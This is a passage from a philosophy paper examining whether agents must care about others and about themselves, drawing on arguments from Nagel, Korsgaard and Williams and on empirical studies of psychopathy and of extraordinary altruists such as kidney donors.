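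A Humean might object to line 1, because it gives Iris a reason that doesn't depend on what she wants. An egoist who cares about his own future can accept line 1 but question the comparison with prudence. He can say that next year's pain matters to Iris now because it will be hers, but Tom's pain will never be hers. Williams makes this objection in a footnote, saying that thinking about how one's life fits together over time makes the difference between one's own prospects and other people's look larger.

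The egoist can also accept that other people are real and refuse line 4. Compare two principles:

- Everyone has a reason to relieve his or her own pain.
- Everyone has a reason to relieve anyone's pain.

Both principles apply to all people equally. If Iris accepts only the narrower one, she can believe that Tom's pain is as real as hers and gives him as strong a reason to stop it as hers gives her. She only denies that his pain gives her a reason to stop it. This doesn't make her a solipsist, because a solipsist would deny that Tom is in pain.

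Williams agrees that the egoist would have trouble defending the claim that it was all right for him to hurt people but not for them to hurt him. The egoist would have to say what made him special, and Williams considers two answers Caligula might give. "I'm the Emperor" appeals to the value of emperors, which isn't egoism, and "I'm me" is something anyone could say. But the egoist doesn't have to claim that he is special. If people attack him for their own advantage, he can admit that they have reason to, and still do his best to stop them.

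Powell also argues, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, that the argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail. Stuart Rachels (2002) examines several related arguments from Nagel's work, all meant to show that a reason to end my pain is a reason for everyone to end it. One begins from the thought that my pain seems bad when I reflect on it, even if I don't consider that it is mine. Rachels concludes that all but one "fail utterly", so the egoist still has at least one to answer.

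Nagel's conclusion is about what agents have reason to want. He counts altruism among the rational requirements on desire and action, and an agent can break such a requirement, as Parfit's man does when he doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If Nagel is right, an egoist is making a serious mistake, but he still wants things and acts to get them.

### Korsgaard's argument that reasons are public

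Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone won't move the egoist. It can make Iris admit that Tom's desires are reasons for him, just as hers are for her, without making her share his reasons. In her view the mistake is to suppose that our reasons start out private, so that we then need an argument to make them public. Her own argument, in outline, is:

1. A person who can reflect on what she does needs reasons for acting.
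2. She finds those reasons in her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as being a doctor or somebody's friend.
3. Valuing these identities commits her to valuing her humanity, which makes it possible to have them.
4. Reasons are essentially public, so none of them can have force for only one person.
5. So she must also value the humanity of other people.

Korsgaard supports line 4 by comparing reasons with language. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could not be a language that only one person could understand, and she thinks, on similar grounds, that no reason could be purely private.

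An egoist should ask whether calling a reason "public" means that other people can understand it or that it gives them a reason too. The comparison with language seems to support only the first, weaker sense. If Tom attacks Iris's queen at chess, she can understand his reason, and could explain it to a spectator, without having any reason to let him take the queen.

Korsgaard could say that chess is a special case, because the players have agreed to compete. She could add that when Tom shouts that Iris is standing on his hand, Iris can hardly hear this as only a report that he has a reason to want her to move. Most of us would feel that he had given us a reason, but most of us already care about other people, at least a little. An egoist might move only to stop the shouting, and it isn't clear that he would have misunderstood anything Tom said.

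In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard asks why moral claims have authority over us, especially when they are hard to meet. Her answer begins from what an agent must value in order to act at all, but it is an account of what agents are committed to valuing, which may differ from what they actually value. In the same way, a student who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to theorems she has never thought of and may even deny. So even if the argument works, there could be an egoist who hasn't seen what he is committed to.

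Valuing someone's humanity may not involve wanting her life to go well, either. Mogensen thought that we could wrong Artemis by interfering with her choices even if she had no well-being. We could respect her by leaving her alone, and we might be able to respect people who have well-being in the same way.

An interpretationist might try to turn these claims about reasons into claims about desires. If people ought to care about each other, and we should charitably interpret Karl as wanting what he ought to want, then we should presume that he cares about somebody. This presumption would help us interpret him when his behaviour is consistent with both caring and not caring. But suppose Karl drops every kindness as soon as it stops benefiting him, even when he is sure that nobody will know. Lewis would let evidence like this override the presumption. To show that an agent like Karl is impossible,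 we would have to show that lacking concern for others made the rest of his behaviour unintelligible.

### Whether thought requires concern

Davidson held that only creatures who communicate can have thoughts. Someone might try to build on this to reach a conclusion about what agents actually want:

1. An agent can have beliefs and desires about definite things only if it communicates with others.
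2. To communicate with others, it must treat them as having minds and accept that they may sometimes be right when it is wrong.
3. It can't treat others in this way without caring, at least a little, how their lives go.
4. So every agent wants someone else's life to go well.

Even setting aside Ludwig's doubts about line 1, an egoist can accept lines 1 and 2 and reject line 3. Suppose a prospector asks the people in a valley where the river floods. She compares their answers, notices that two of them have reason to mislead her, and changes her mind about where to dig. She treats them as thinkers who may know better than she does. But she needs them only to be well informed and honest, and may not care whether they are happy.

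Line 3 might seem more plausible for thoughts about pain. Williams mentions a view, inspired by Wittgenstein, on which understanding that people are in pain is bound up with ordinary human responses to pain, including sympathy and help. He accepts that this may be true of a society in general, but not of each person in it. A sufficiently unpleasant man may show that he knows someone is in pain precisely by having no inclination to help. (People with psychopathy are the obvious real cases to compare.)

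A defender could reply that the egoist depends on other people's concern, since somebody fed him, taught him to speak and kept him from falling into the fire. Williams grants that no society could survive without some altruism, and that without a society an egoist could have neither his projects nor the ideas he needs to form them. This explains why any society must make most of its members care about others to some extent. But it gives the egoist no reason to change, since his selfishness hasn't brought the society down. Asking him what would happen if everyone were like him won't move him either, because only someone who already cared about fairness would see the point of the question.

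Even if nobody could learn to talk without being fond of the people who taught her, an egoist might have lost that fondness as an adult and kept her language. The concern-for-others requirement applies to every agent at every time, so one such adult would refute it.

### Cooperation without concern

An egoist who lives among other people will often help them, and may do so reliably for years. Suppose that Iris and Tom have both recovered. Each month, each of them can do a chore for the other that costs the helper 2 and benefits the other by 5. Tom will help Iris every month unless she lets him down, after which he will never help her again. If δ is the probability that there will be another month, Iris can expect this much from always helping:

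3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If she stops helping, she gets 5 this month and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good for her when 3 / (1 − δ) is at least 5, or when δ is at least 0.4. Even if she cares only about herself, Iris will then help Tom for as long as she expects the arrangement to go on.

Suppose Iris discovers that Tom is leaving for good tomorrow, and Tom doesn't know that she knows. Helping him today can't earn her anything, so if she wants only her own good, she will stop helping. If she gives Tom's gains a weight of *w* compared with her own, she will help when 5*w* is greater than 2, which means *w* is greater than 0.4.

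But even if Iris stops, she may not be an egoist. With a *w* of 0.1, she cares about Tom too little to do a chore that lowers her own well-being by 2, but she would do one that lowered it by 0.3 and benefited him just as much. Since even a weak desire can satisfy the concern-for-others requirement, the fairest test is whether an agent will do anything for someone else when helping barely reduces its own well-being and brings no return. Iris might still help out of habit or to avoid feeling guilty, so we would also want to know what she would choose if she knew she would forget the whole thing afterwards.

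Iris might also do better for herself by coming to care about Tom. Butler thought that people who attend too closely to their own happiness miss much of what they could enjoy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Jones who cares only about himself and so ends up friendless and unhappy. If Iris tried to care about Tom for this reason and became really fond of him, her desire for his good would be other-regarding despite its selfish origin, because a desire's cause does not determine its object. Until then, her desire to become his friend would be only instrumental, and she might never become fond of him.

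## Psychopathy: agents with little concern for others

Iris was an invented egoist, and we can stipulate whatever we like about an invented person. People high in psychopathy may be real examples of agents who care about nobody else. Clinicians describe them as callous, manipulative and untroubled by guilt, yet we have little difficulty explaining what they do. Suppose Victor befriends a lonely widow, finds out which songs she used to dance to with her husband, plays them for her and leaves a month later with her savings. He wanted the money and believed that the songs would make her trust him. If he has no final desire that her life go well, or anyone else's, he seems to refute the concern-for-others requirement:

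1. Some people high in psychopathy are interpretable agents.
2. At least one of them has no final desire that anyone else's life go well.
3. So not every interpretable agent has an other-regarding desire.

One person who cared about no one would be enough to establish line 2, but nearly all of the research compares groups. Members of a group may care less about others on average even though each of them cares a little, and a group with an ordinary average could still include someone who cared about no one.

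### What a high score means

Researchers who work with offenders usually measure psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reviews his records and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a digest of recent research for clinicians, gives 25 or 30 as the usual threshold for psychopathy.

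Four of the checklist's items, including callousness and lack of remorse, make up its affective, or emotional, part. The rest cover such things as superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and a criminal record. Someone who got 0 on all four affective items could still score 32 in total. That would be unusual, but it means we can't tell how much a man cares about other people from his total score. Even a 2 for callousness is an assessor's judgement about how he has generally treated people, so he might still love his brother.

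In children and teenagers, researchers look for callous-unemotional traits. As *The anatomy of empathy* explains, the psychiatric manual DSM-5 calls these traits "limited prosocial emotions", which suggests that the child still has some concern for others.

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought the deficit was total. He compared the psychopath, who can repeat the words for values without grasping what they mean, to a colour-blind man. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, argues that the evidence supports only a difference of degree. For example, people high in psychopathy respond less fearfully than others, but they do feel fear. Concern for others may also come in degrees, with people who give a kidney to a stranger near one end and people like Victor near the other. If so, people like Victor may have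 very little concern for others rather than none.

### Whether they understand right and wrong

A defender of the requirement might dispute line 1 by arguing that someone who cared about nobody would not understand harm, and so could not have the beliefs we ascribe to Victor. The best-known evidence on this comes from the moral/conventional task, which the psychologist James Blair gave to psychopathic adults in 1995.

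*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) describes the task in detail. The experimenter reads out eight short stories about misbehaviour at school. Four involve moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and four involve conventional ones, such as two children talking in class. Participants say whether each act is all right, how bad it is on a scale from 1 to 10, and why. The experimenter then asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. From about age three, children usually think that a teacher can permit talking but not hitting.

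*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that Blair's participants were psychiatric patients with the legal classification of Psychopathic Disorder. There were only twenty, ten high in psychopathy and ten not. The high scorers failed to separate the two kinds of act. Surprisingly, they tended to say that a teacher couldn't permit any of the acts, not even talking in class. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why something was wrong. A second study that year had similar results for bad behaviour, but the two groups did not differ in how they judged good deeds.

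Blair suggested that the patients saw all rules as alike and called everything wrong to look reformed. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the same answers could mean that they saw every rule as a moral one.

Later studies have mostly found smaller differences or none. Dolan and Fullam tested 115 male offenders aged 13 to 18. Under the ordinary rules, those with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the rest did. But when the teacher allowed the acts, they distinguished them less than offenders with moderate scores did.

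In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove prisoners' temptation to look reformed. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they answered. But according to Levy, prisoners who scored higher on the affective part of the checklist did worse, and intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in answers.

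Levy also objects that this version no longer tests what prisoners themselves think is wrong, because they can answer by predicting what most people would say, as an anthropologist can in a society whose morality she rejects. But the wider evidence gives little support for a gross moral deficit. Larsen cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies and 4,376 people, which found that any differences in moral judgement were far from robust.

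Line 1 holds whoever is right about this. If Levy is correct, people high in psychopathy have learned to predict other people's moral views without sharing them, which would be hard to do without many accurate beliefs about what others think. The studies provide less evidence about line 2, because a person can know that an act is wrong and not care. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The result is only suggestive, because the participants were students answering hypothetical questions.

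### Feeling with other people

Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched video clips of hands, including a hand being hurt. When everyone just watched, brain regions that respond when people have such experiences themselves were less active in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers then asked everyone to feel with the people in the clips, the difference shrank markedly. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* cautions that, because the findings are purely neural, inferring how well the offenders understood others' feelings is somewhat speculative.

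Many earlier experiments only asked people to watch. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* argues that such experiments can show that psychopathic people don't respond normally, but not that they are unable to.

However, an instruction may not always be enough. *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), from Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, summarises a study in which participants looked at painful scenarios and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. Participants who scored high on psychopathy showed the most activity in brain areas related to empathy when they imagined being hurt themselves, but less than low scorers when they imagined someone else being hurt.

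When asked, a person may be able to share someone's feeling without wanting them to feel better. Victor could vividly imagine the widow's loneliness and use what he learned to rob her.

Reviews disagree about how large the deficit in empathy is. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy (understanding what those feelings are). If the scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the high group has more affective empathy than about a third of the comparison group.

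According to Palo Alto University, a more sceptical 2025 review by Larsen and three colleagues covered 66 studies of 5,711 people whom assessors had scored on the Hare scales. Only 182 of the 1,672 results, about 11 per cent, were statistically significant, and the reviewers found little evidence that high scorers lack empathy.

Counting significant results is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. But these studies averaged about 87 people. If each had compared two groups of equal size whose true difference was 0.40 standard deviations, nearly half of the results should have been significant. So the true difference was probably smaller than that, at least on these tests, many of which asked people only to name the emotion on a face.

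Questionnaires may explain part of the disagreement, since someone who describes himself as unfeeling on one will probably do so on another. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) gave 227 adults both questionnaires and a picture task. Those with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at understanding other people's feelings, but they were no worse at choosing which of four words described the feelings of a person in a photograph. They also reported sharing those feelings less, both on the questionnaire and in the picture task, but the task too relied on people's own ratings of how much they empathised.

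### Effort for oneself and for others

We can learn more about what someone wants by seeing what they will do to get it. In a typical effort task, people choose between resting for a small reward and squeezing a handle for a larger one. The reward sometimes goes to them and sometimes to a stranger. In *Prosocial apathy when helping others is too much effort*, people were less willing to choose hard tasks for someone else than for themselves, and they squeezed less hard even when they had chosen to help.

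People with more psychopathic traits seem to be even more selfish. *Individual differences in empathy are associated with apathy-motivation* cites evidence that, in the general population, people with more of these traits show a larger drop in willingness to make an effort when the reward is for someone else rather than themselves. Gaule, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *Reduced prosocial motivation and effort in adolescents with conduct problems* that adolescents with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits were less motivated to help others and put less effort into helping.

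These tasks may underestimate how much people care about others, because not earning money for a stranger is different from letting him suffer. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, people were as willing to work to reduce a stranger's pain as to reduce their own. But psychopathy appears to matter when harm is at stake too. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found that people with more of the affective features of psychopathy made less effort to benefit others and were less averse to harming them.

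All of this is evidence of weaker concern, but it would be very hard for such a task to show that someone had none. As with Iris's chores, someone who cares only slightly about a stranger will refuse the same demanding tasks as someone who doesn't care at all. An experimenter can't tell the two apart until she offers them a task that takes almost no effort. If Victor accepts it, she still has to check that he isn't just trying to impress her.

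### Poor regard for one's own future

Many people high in psychopathy look after their own interests badly, although Victor may sound like a clear-headed egoist who sacrifices other people for his own benefit. In an early study of 231 prisoners, 80 per cent of those high in psychopathy had broken the terms of their release within three years, while 25 per cent of the others were back in prison. We should treat these figures with care, since the checklist itself gives points for breaking the terms of an earlier release. Palo Alto University also reports that later meta-analyses found at best a moderate correlation between checklist scores and such outcomes.

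Levy cites evidence that psychopaths have deficits in mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. He argues that these deficits keep them from fully understanding what makes being a person valuable, and so from intending the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. Some may not mind their own distress in the usual way. One psychopathic sex offender told a prison interviewer that he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant.

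Several philosophers treat this imprudence as a clue to what is wrong with psychopaths. Heidi Maibom argues that their practical reasoning is impaired, which could help explain their immorality. Jeanette Kennett thinks they fail to treat considerations as reasons, including considerations about their own future. Gary Watson connects their disregard for themselves and others with a general inability to value things, as opposed to merely wanting them. Nagel might have welcomed these suggestions, since he modelled concern for others on prudence. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Peter Railton has also used psychopaths' cognitive deficits in an argument about AI.

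If the two kinds of concern depended on each other, nobody could care about their own future without caring about someone else, so a prudent egoist would be impossible. But they might only share a cause, just as a power cut can stop both a lift and a fridge although neither needs the other to work.

*Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* suggests a possible shared cause. We learn that hitting people is bad by associating it with the victim's distress, which we find unpleasant. People with psychopathy have severe difficulty learning this way, which could also make it harder for them to learn from what hurts them.

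Some studies measure concern for oneself and concern for others in the same people. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, dementia patients with more callous traits were less averse to harming others and, to a lesser extent, to harming themselves. *The role of subclinical psychopathic traits on experimentally induced self- and other-compassion* found that people with more psychopathic traits began with less compassion for others and for themselves. Both results fit either explanation. But the second study's self-compassion exercise was generally more effective for people with more psychopathic traits, which suggests that someone can come to care more about himself without first caring more about others.

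The way researchers score psychopathy also exaggerates the link with imprudence. Five of the checklist's items, worth 10 points, cover an impulsive and irresponsible way of life. If the cut-off is 30, a man who scores 0 on all five can reach it only by getting full marks on every other item, so an assessor will hardly ever classify a prudent man as psychopathic, however callous he is.

Outside psychopathy, people who are callous but prudent may be found among those high in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others in a calculating way. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of 5,328 people and found that affective empathy correlated at −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.35 with psychopathy. Questionnaires for the two traits overlap, so this comparison isn't decisive, but if callousness required imprudence, we would expect a much weaker correlation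 with Machiavellianism. Imprudence doesn't seem to require callousness either, since many devoted parents neglect their own health and savings. Callousness and imprudence therefore seem more likely to share a cause than to depend on each other.

Even if nobody could care about their distant future without caring about others, that wouldn't show that every agent must care about others, because an agent might live entirely for the present. In the earlier model, an agent needed three of five core desires. A man who didn't care about his own future or about a companion's life could still want his life to go well now, want to know what was happening around him and want to do things skilfully. He would have the three core desires he needs, including one for well-being, so he would also meet the well-being requirement.

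### What a defender can say

Victor's frauds work only because most people are fairly kind and trusting. But someone can depend on other people's concern without having any himself, as we saw with Williams's egoist. Ludwig's imagined island of sociopaths casts doubt even on the idea that every community needs such concern, though it is much weaker evidence than a real island would be.

A defender might also say that Victor could love his daughter. An agent needs concern for only one other person to meet the requirement, so if he loves her, he meets it. We would need to know whether he wants her to do well for her own sake or only likes having a daughter who admires him. Suppose she needs an operation, and he can pay for it only if she never finds out and he forgets that he paid. If he pays, he probably cares about her. Every person researchers have studied may care about someone in this way,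 and we couldn't tell from the checklist. But we could explain why Victor played the widow's songs without mentioning a daughter, and his frauds would make just as much sense if he had no one he cared about.

Larsen's view suggests a simpler reply, that people high in psychopathy have reduced concern for others but never lack it completely. Meffert's results fit this reply, since the offenders could apparently respond to other people's pain when asked to. The experiments on empathy and effort don't refute it, so line 2 remains unproven. If the reply is right, psychopathy is not a counterexample to the requirement. But the requirement covers every possible agent, so it could be false even if every actual psychopath cared slightly about someone.

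Suppose Victor gives the widow's good, and everyone else's, a tenth of the weight he gives his own, and that this weight then falls to a hundredth and later to a thousandth. At each weight he robs her for the same reason, and we can explain and predict his actions equally well. A defender of the requirement that agents have some concern for others would have to explain why Victor would no longer count as wanting her money once the weight reached zero. The holistic account offers no such explanation, because it allows an agent to lack any one core desire as long as it has enough of the others.

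## Exceptional altruism: agents who give others unusual weight

Unlike Victor, some people are far kinder than most. In Michigan in 2015, Wayne Trivette and Timothy Holtz injured themselves forcing open the door of a burning vehicle to save the driver, who survived (Kalenscher, 2017). Other people have given a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who decide to be vegetarians, cites estimates of more than 1,000 such donations in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022.

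If some of these people cared only about others, they would be counterexamples to the self-regard requirement. But an egoist will say that even they ultimately want only praise or a clear conscience. So we first need to know whether concern for others is ever a final desire.

### Batson's escape experiments

In an old story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Thomas Hobbes gave money to a beggar and explained that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for a way to tell these two motives apart. Someone who wants only to stop feeling distressed can either help or leave. But as In-Mind's *Altruism* points out, leaving does nothing for the person who is suffering, so it won't satisfy someone who wants that person to be better off.

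In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched another student, Elaine, perform a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. They thought they were watching her live on closed-circuit television, but Elaine was working with the experimenters and the film was a recording. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

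The experimenters made escape easy for some students by telling them that they could go home if they refused to take the shocks. They told the others that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials. They varied empathy by giving each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very similar to or very different from those the student had given some weeks before, because earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them. The table shows what share of the students agreed to take the shocks.

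| | Elaine is unlike the student | Elaine is like the student |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Must watch eight more trials | 64% | 82% |

When Elaine was unlike them, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, as we would expect from Hobbes's second motive. When she was like them, nearly all helped even though they could have left. Each group had only eleven students, so the gap between 82 and 91 per cent is a single student and isn't meaningful. But the gap between 18 and 91 per cent is the difference between two students helping and ten, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about two of every thousand experiments.

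The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several further experiments by Batson's group with the same pattern and one exception, in which the experimenters told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. Batson explains this by saying that their desire to help was real but weaker than their desire to avoid pain. That is reasonable, because a final desire doesn't have to be strong. Still, these students were more willing to take the shocks when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, so they were probably acting at least partly to relieve their own distress.

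### Other selfish explanations

An egoist can reply that the students expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left, so only helping her would have ended their distress. Lincoln explained saving the piglets the same way. In 2009, Eric Stocks and his colleagues ran something like Williams's test of this explanation. They varied how easily people thought they could put the sufferer out of their minds. Those who felt empathy were more likely to help even when they expected to forget fairly easily.

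A 1986 experiment tested whether students who imagine a person's feelings help more because they fear what others would think of them. Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters asked some to imagine how Janet felt and others to study objectively how she got her message across. Each student then had an unexpected chance to spend time with Janet. In one version, the students answered in sealed envelopes and believed that, if they refused, Janet would never know that anyone had asked them. In the other, both Janet and the experimenter would learn their answers. In both versions, the students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time.

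A different objection is that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person. In 1997, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked people which of seven pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented their relationship with someone they might help. They also asked how readily people would use the word "we" to describe that relationship. They argued that this sense of oneness, not empathy, led people to help. If you think of someone else as yourself, helping her is not other-regarding, just as John's desire to help the man in the mirror would have been self-regarding if he had recognised himself. But we can feel very close to a friend and still know that she is a separate person and that only she is getting the shocks. Batson's group also repeated the work with what they considered better methods, and found that empathy did contribute to helping.

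Most of these experiments were small, but a preregistered online study of 680 people in 2018 clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. It provides weaker evidence about what the helpers ultimately wanted. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defended the claim that empathy produces a final desire to benefit the other person, and Batson later concluded that no known egoistic explanation could account for the results.

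The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why students' willingness to help Janet doesn't yet show that people have other-regarding desires. Students who thought God would punish them for ignoring someone they pitied had a selfish reason to help her, even if sealed envelopes kept other people from finding out. People may also help to uphold a moral principle, to comply with a social norm, or out of habit, without wanting anything further. If they do, egoism is false, but that wouldn't show that anyone has an other-regarding desire.

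The experiments make it likely, though not certain, that some people want strangers to be better off for the strangers' own sake. Many more students helped Elaine when she shared their interests. A norm of looking after people like oneself might explain this, but it is simpler to suppose that the students felt sorry for her and wanted the shocks to stop, and nothing in the experiments counts strongly against that explanation.

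### People who give a kidney to a stranger

In 2014, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues at Georgetown University compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 people who had not. They scanned the participants' brains while showing them fearful, angry and neutral faces. Marsh was interested in the amygdala, a small structure involved in processing emotion, because in some people high in psychopathy it is smaller and responds weakly to other people's fear.

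The donors differed in the opposite direction. According to Discover's *Seat of Selflessness Found in Brains of Extreme Altruists*, the donors' right amygdala was 8 per cent larger. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of such research, adds that it was larger even after adjusting for total brain size, and that donors responded less than others to angry faces. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* reports that fearful faces produced more activity in the donors' right amygdala and that donors were relatively better at recognising fear.

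We shouldn't conclude too much from the brains of 19 people, especially as Marsh told the radio station WFDD that most of the tests found no difference between donors and others. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain studies, links altruistic decisions to a widely distributed network rather than any one region. *Psychopathy and Pride* gives reasons to doubt that psychopathy and heroism are opposite ends of one scale. Fearlessness may help someone run into a burning building, whereas organ donors usually deliberate for a long time, and several studies have found that people who behave heroically also tend to behave antisocially. In any case, the ability to notice fear would be useful to Victor too.

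The British Psychological Society describes a later experiment in which 25 donors and 27 other people experienced pain themselves and watched a stranger in pain. The donors' brain activity in the two situations overlapped more than the other group's. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, this difference appeared when people just watched the stranger's pain, but disappeared when the researchers prompted everyone to empathise. Psychopathic offenders, as we saw, responded more like other people when they received a similar instruction. Perhaps these groups differ less in whether they can share someone's pain than in whether they do so unprompted.

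Donors don't seem to regard themselves as unusually kind. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* found that they reported no more empathy or everyday altruism than other people. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), a preregistered study, compared 61 donors with 58 others. The donors were more concerned about harm and more inclined to think we should help people impartially, but no more willing to harm one person to benefit others.

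### How much a stranger counts

We can measure how people weigh others by asking what they would give up for them. In a social discounting task, people imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them. Their closest friend or relative is at number 1, and number 100 is someone they might recognise without knowing the person's name. They then choose repeatedly between keeping a sum of money and giving it up for someone at a particular place on the list. Most people give up less for those further down, roughly in line with this formula:

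*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, *v* is the most the participant would give up for that person, *V*₀ is the undiscounted value, and *k* measures how steeply the participant's generosity falls with distance. Someone at number 50 gets 1 / (1 + 2.5), or about 29 per cent, of the undiscounted value if *k* is 0.05, and about 67 per cent if *k* is 0.01.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, gave this task to 217 exceptional altruists and a comparison group of 58 other people. The logarithm of *k* was on average 1.33 lower among those who had given a kidney to a stranger than in the comparison group, so their *k* was e^(−1.33), or about 0.26, times as large. The table shows how much difference this would make if an ordinary person's *k* were 0.05.

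| Place on the list | Ordinary person (*k* = 0.05) | Kidney donor (*k* = 0.0132) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 67% | 88% |
| 50 | 29% | 60% |
| 100 | 17% | 43% |

We can compare the two groups without the illustrative figure of 0.05. If *V*₀ is the same for both, they give up equal amounts when *k* × *N* is equal. A donor would therefore give up as much for the person at number 100 as an ordinary participant would for the person at about number 26. That estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with any number from 11 to 65.

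This fits an earlier study by Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and others, which found that donors valued a complete stranger's welfare as much as other people valued a good acquaintance's. The study also asked people to show how close they felt to others by placing figures on a screen, and donors placed strangers as far from themselves as everyone else did. Kalenscher takes this as evidence against the idea that donors confuse other people with themselves. He also warns that the money was imaginary, and that the donors presumably knew they were there because of their altruism and may have tried to live up to it.

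The 2023 comparison was part of a larger study of 347 altruists and a comparison group of 207 people. The altruists included aid workers, marrow donors and 27 people who had won medals for heroic rescues. Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they chose also discounted less than the comparison group. Rescuers and marrow donors discounted less on average too, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

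In the questionnaires, four of the six groups of exceptional altruists, including those who had given kidneys to strangers, reported less self-focused distress in emergencies than most people do. This is some evidence against Hobbes's explanation, because if they helped mainly to relieve their own distress, we might expect them to feel more of it. But they were describing themselves, and only after they had helped.

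*Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) traces donors' generosity to how certain brain regions represent the value of other people's welfare. The researchers also trained people in a form of meditation meant to encourage kindness. The training didn't make them more generous, though they found the choices harder. The results from the two tasks agree well, but Marsh's laboratory has produced most of this research, so replications by other groups would make it more convincing.

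### Whether donors care less about themselves

Suppose Ruth could give a kidney to a stranger. The stranger would gain ten good years, and Ruth would bear pain, lost time and risk equivalent to losing half a good year. Let *w* be the weight she gives a stranger's good compared with her own. If nothing else matters to her, she will donate when 10*w* is greater than 0.5, or *w* is greater than 0.05. She could therefore care almost twenty times as much about herself as about the stranger and still donate.

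Even a high *w* doesn't show that someone cares little about herself, because *w* is a ratio. Suppose an ordinary person gives her own good a weight of 10 and a stranger's a weight of 1. Ruth's weights are 10 and 5, and another donor, Paul, has weights of 2 and 1. Ruth and Paul have the same *w* of 0.5, so they make the same choices whenever only their own good and a stranger's are at stake. But Ruth cares about herself as much as an ordinary person does, and more about strangers. Paul cares about strangers only as much as an ordinary person does, and his *w* is as high as Ruth's because he cares much less about himself.

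To tell them apart, we need to consider something else they want. Suppose each is building a boat and gives finishing it a weight of 4, apart from any pleasure it would bring. If finishing the boat would lower the builder's well-being by one unit, Ruth will give up the boat because 10 is more than 4, but Paul will carry on.

No one has tested donors in quite this way, but most of them are probably more like Ruth. Amormino and colleagues expected donors to have different basic values from other people but found no difference. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* suggests that donors' concern for strangers doesn't leave their friends and families worse off. However, hospitals choose donors partly for their good health, so they may turn away many of the people who neglect themselves most.

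None of these studies describes anyone with no concern for himself, and such a person would be hard to identify. A man who dies saving a stranger has shown that he wanted the stranger to live more than he wanted to survive, but he may still have minded dying. The money tasks can't identify such a person either, because even the generous option left participants with something for themselves.

A better test would reverse the one we used for Iris by offering Ruth a benefit that has no downside for her and doesn't affect anyone else, such as relief from a headache that wouldn't affect her work or worry her friends. If she didn't care whether she took it, and would never want anything for her own sake, she would be fully selfless.

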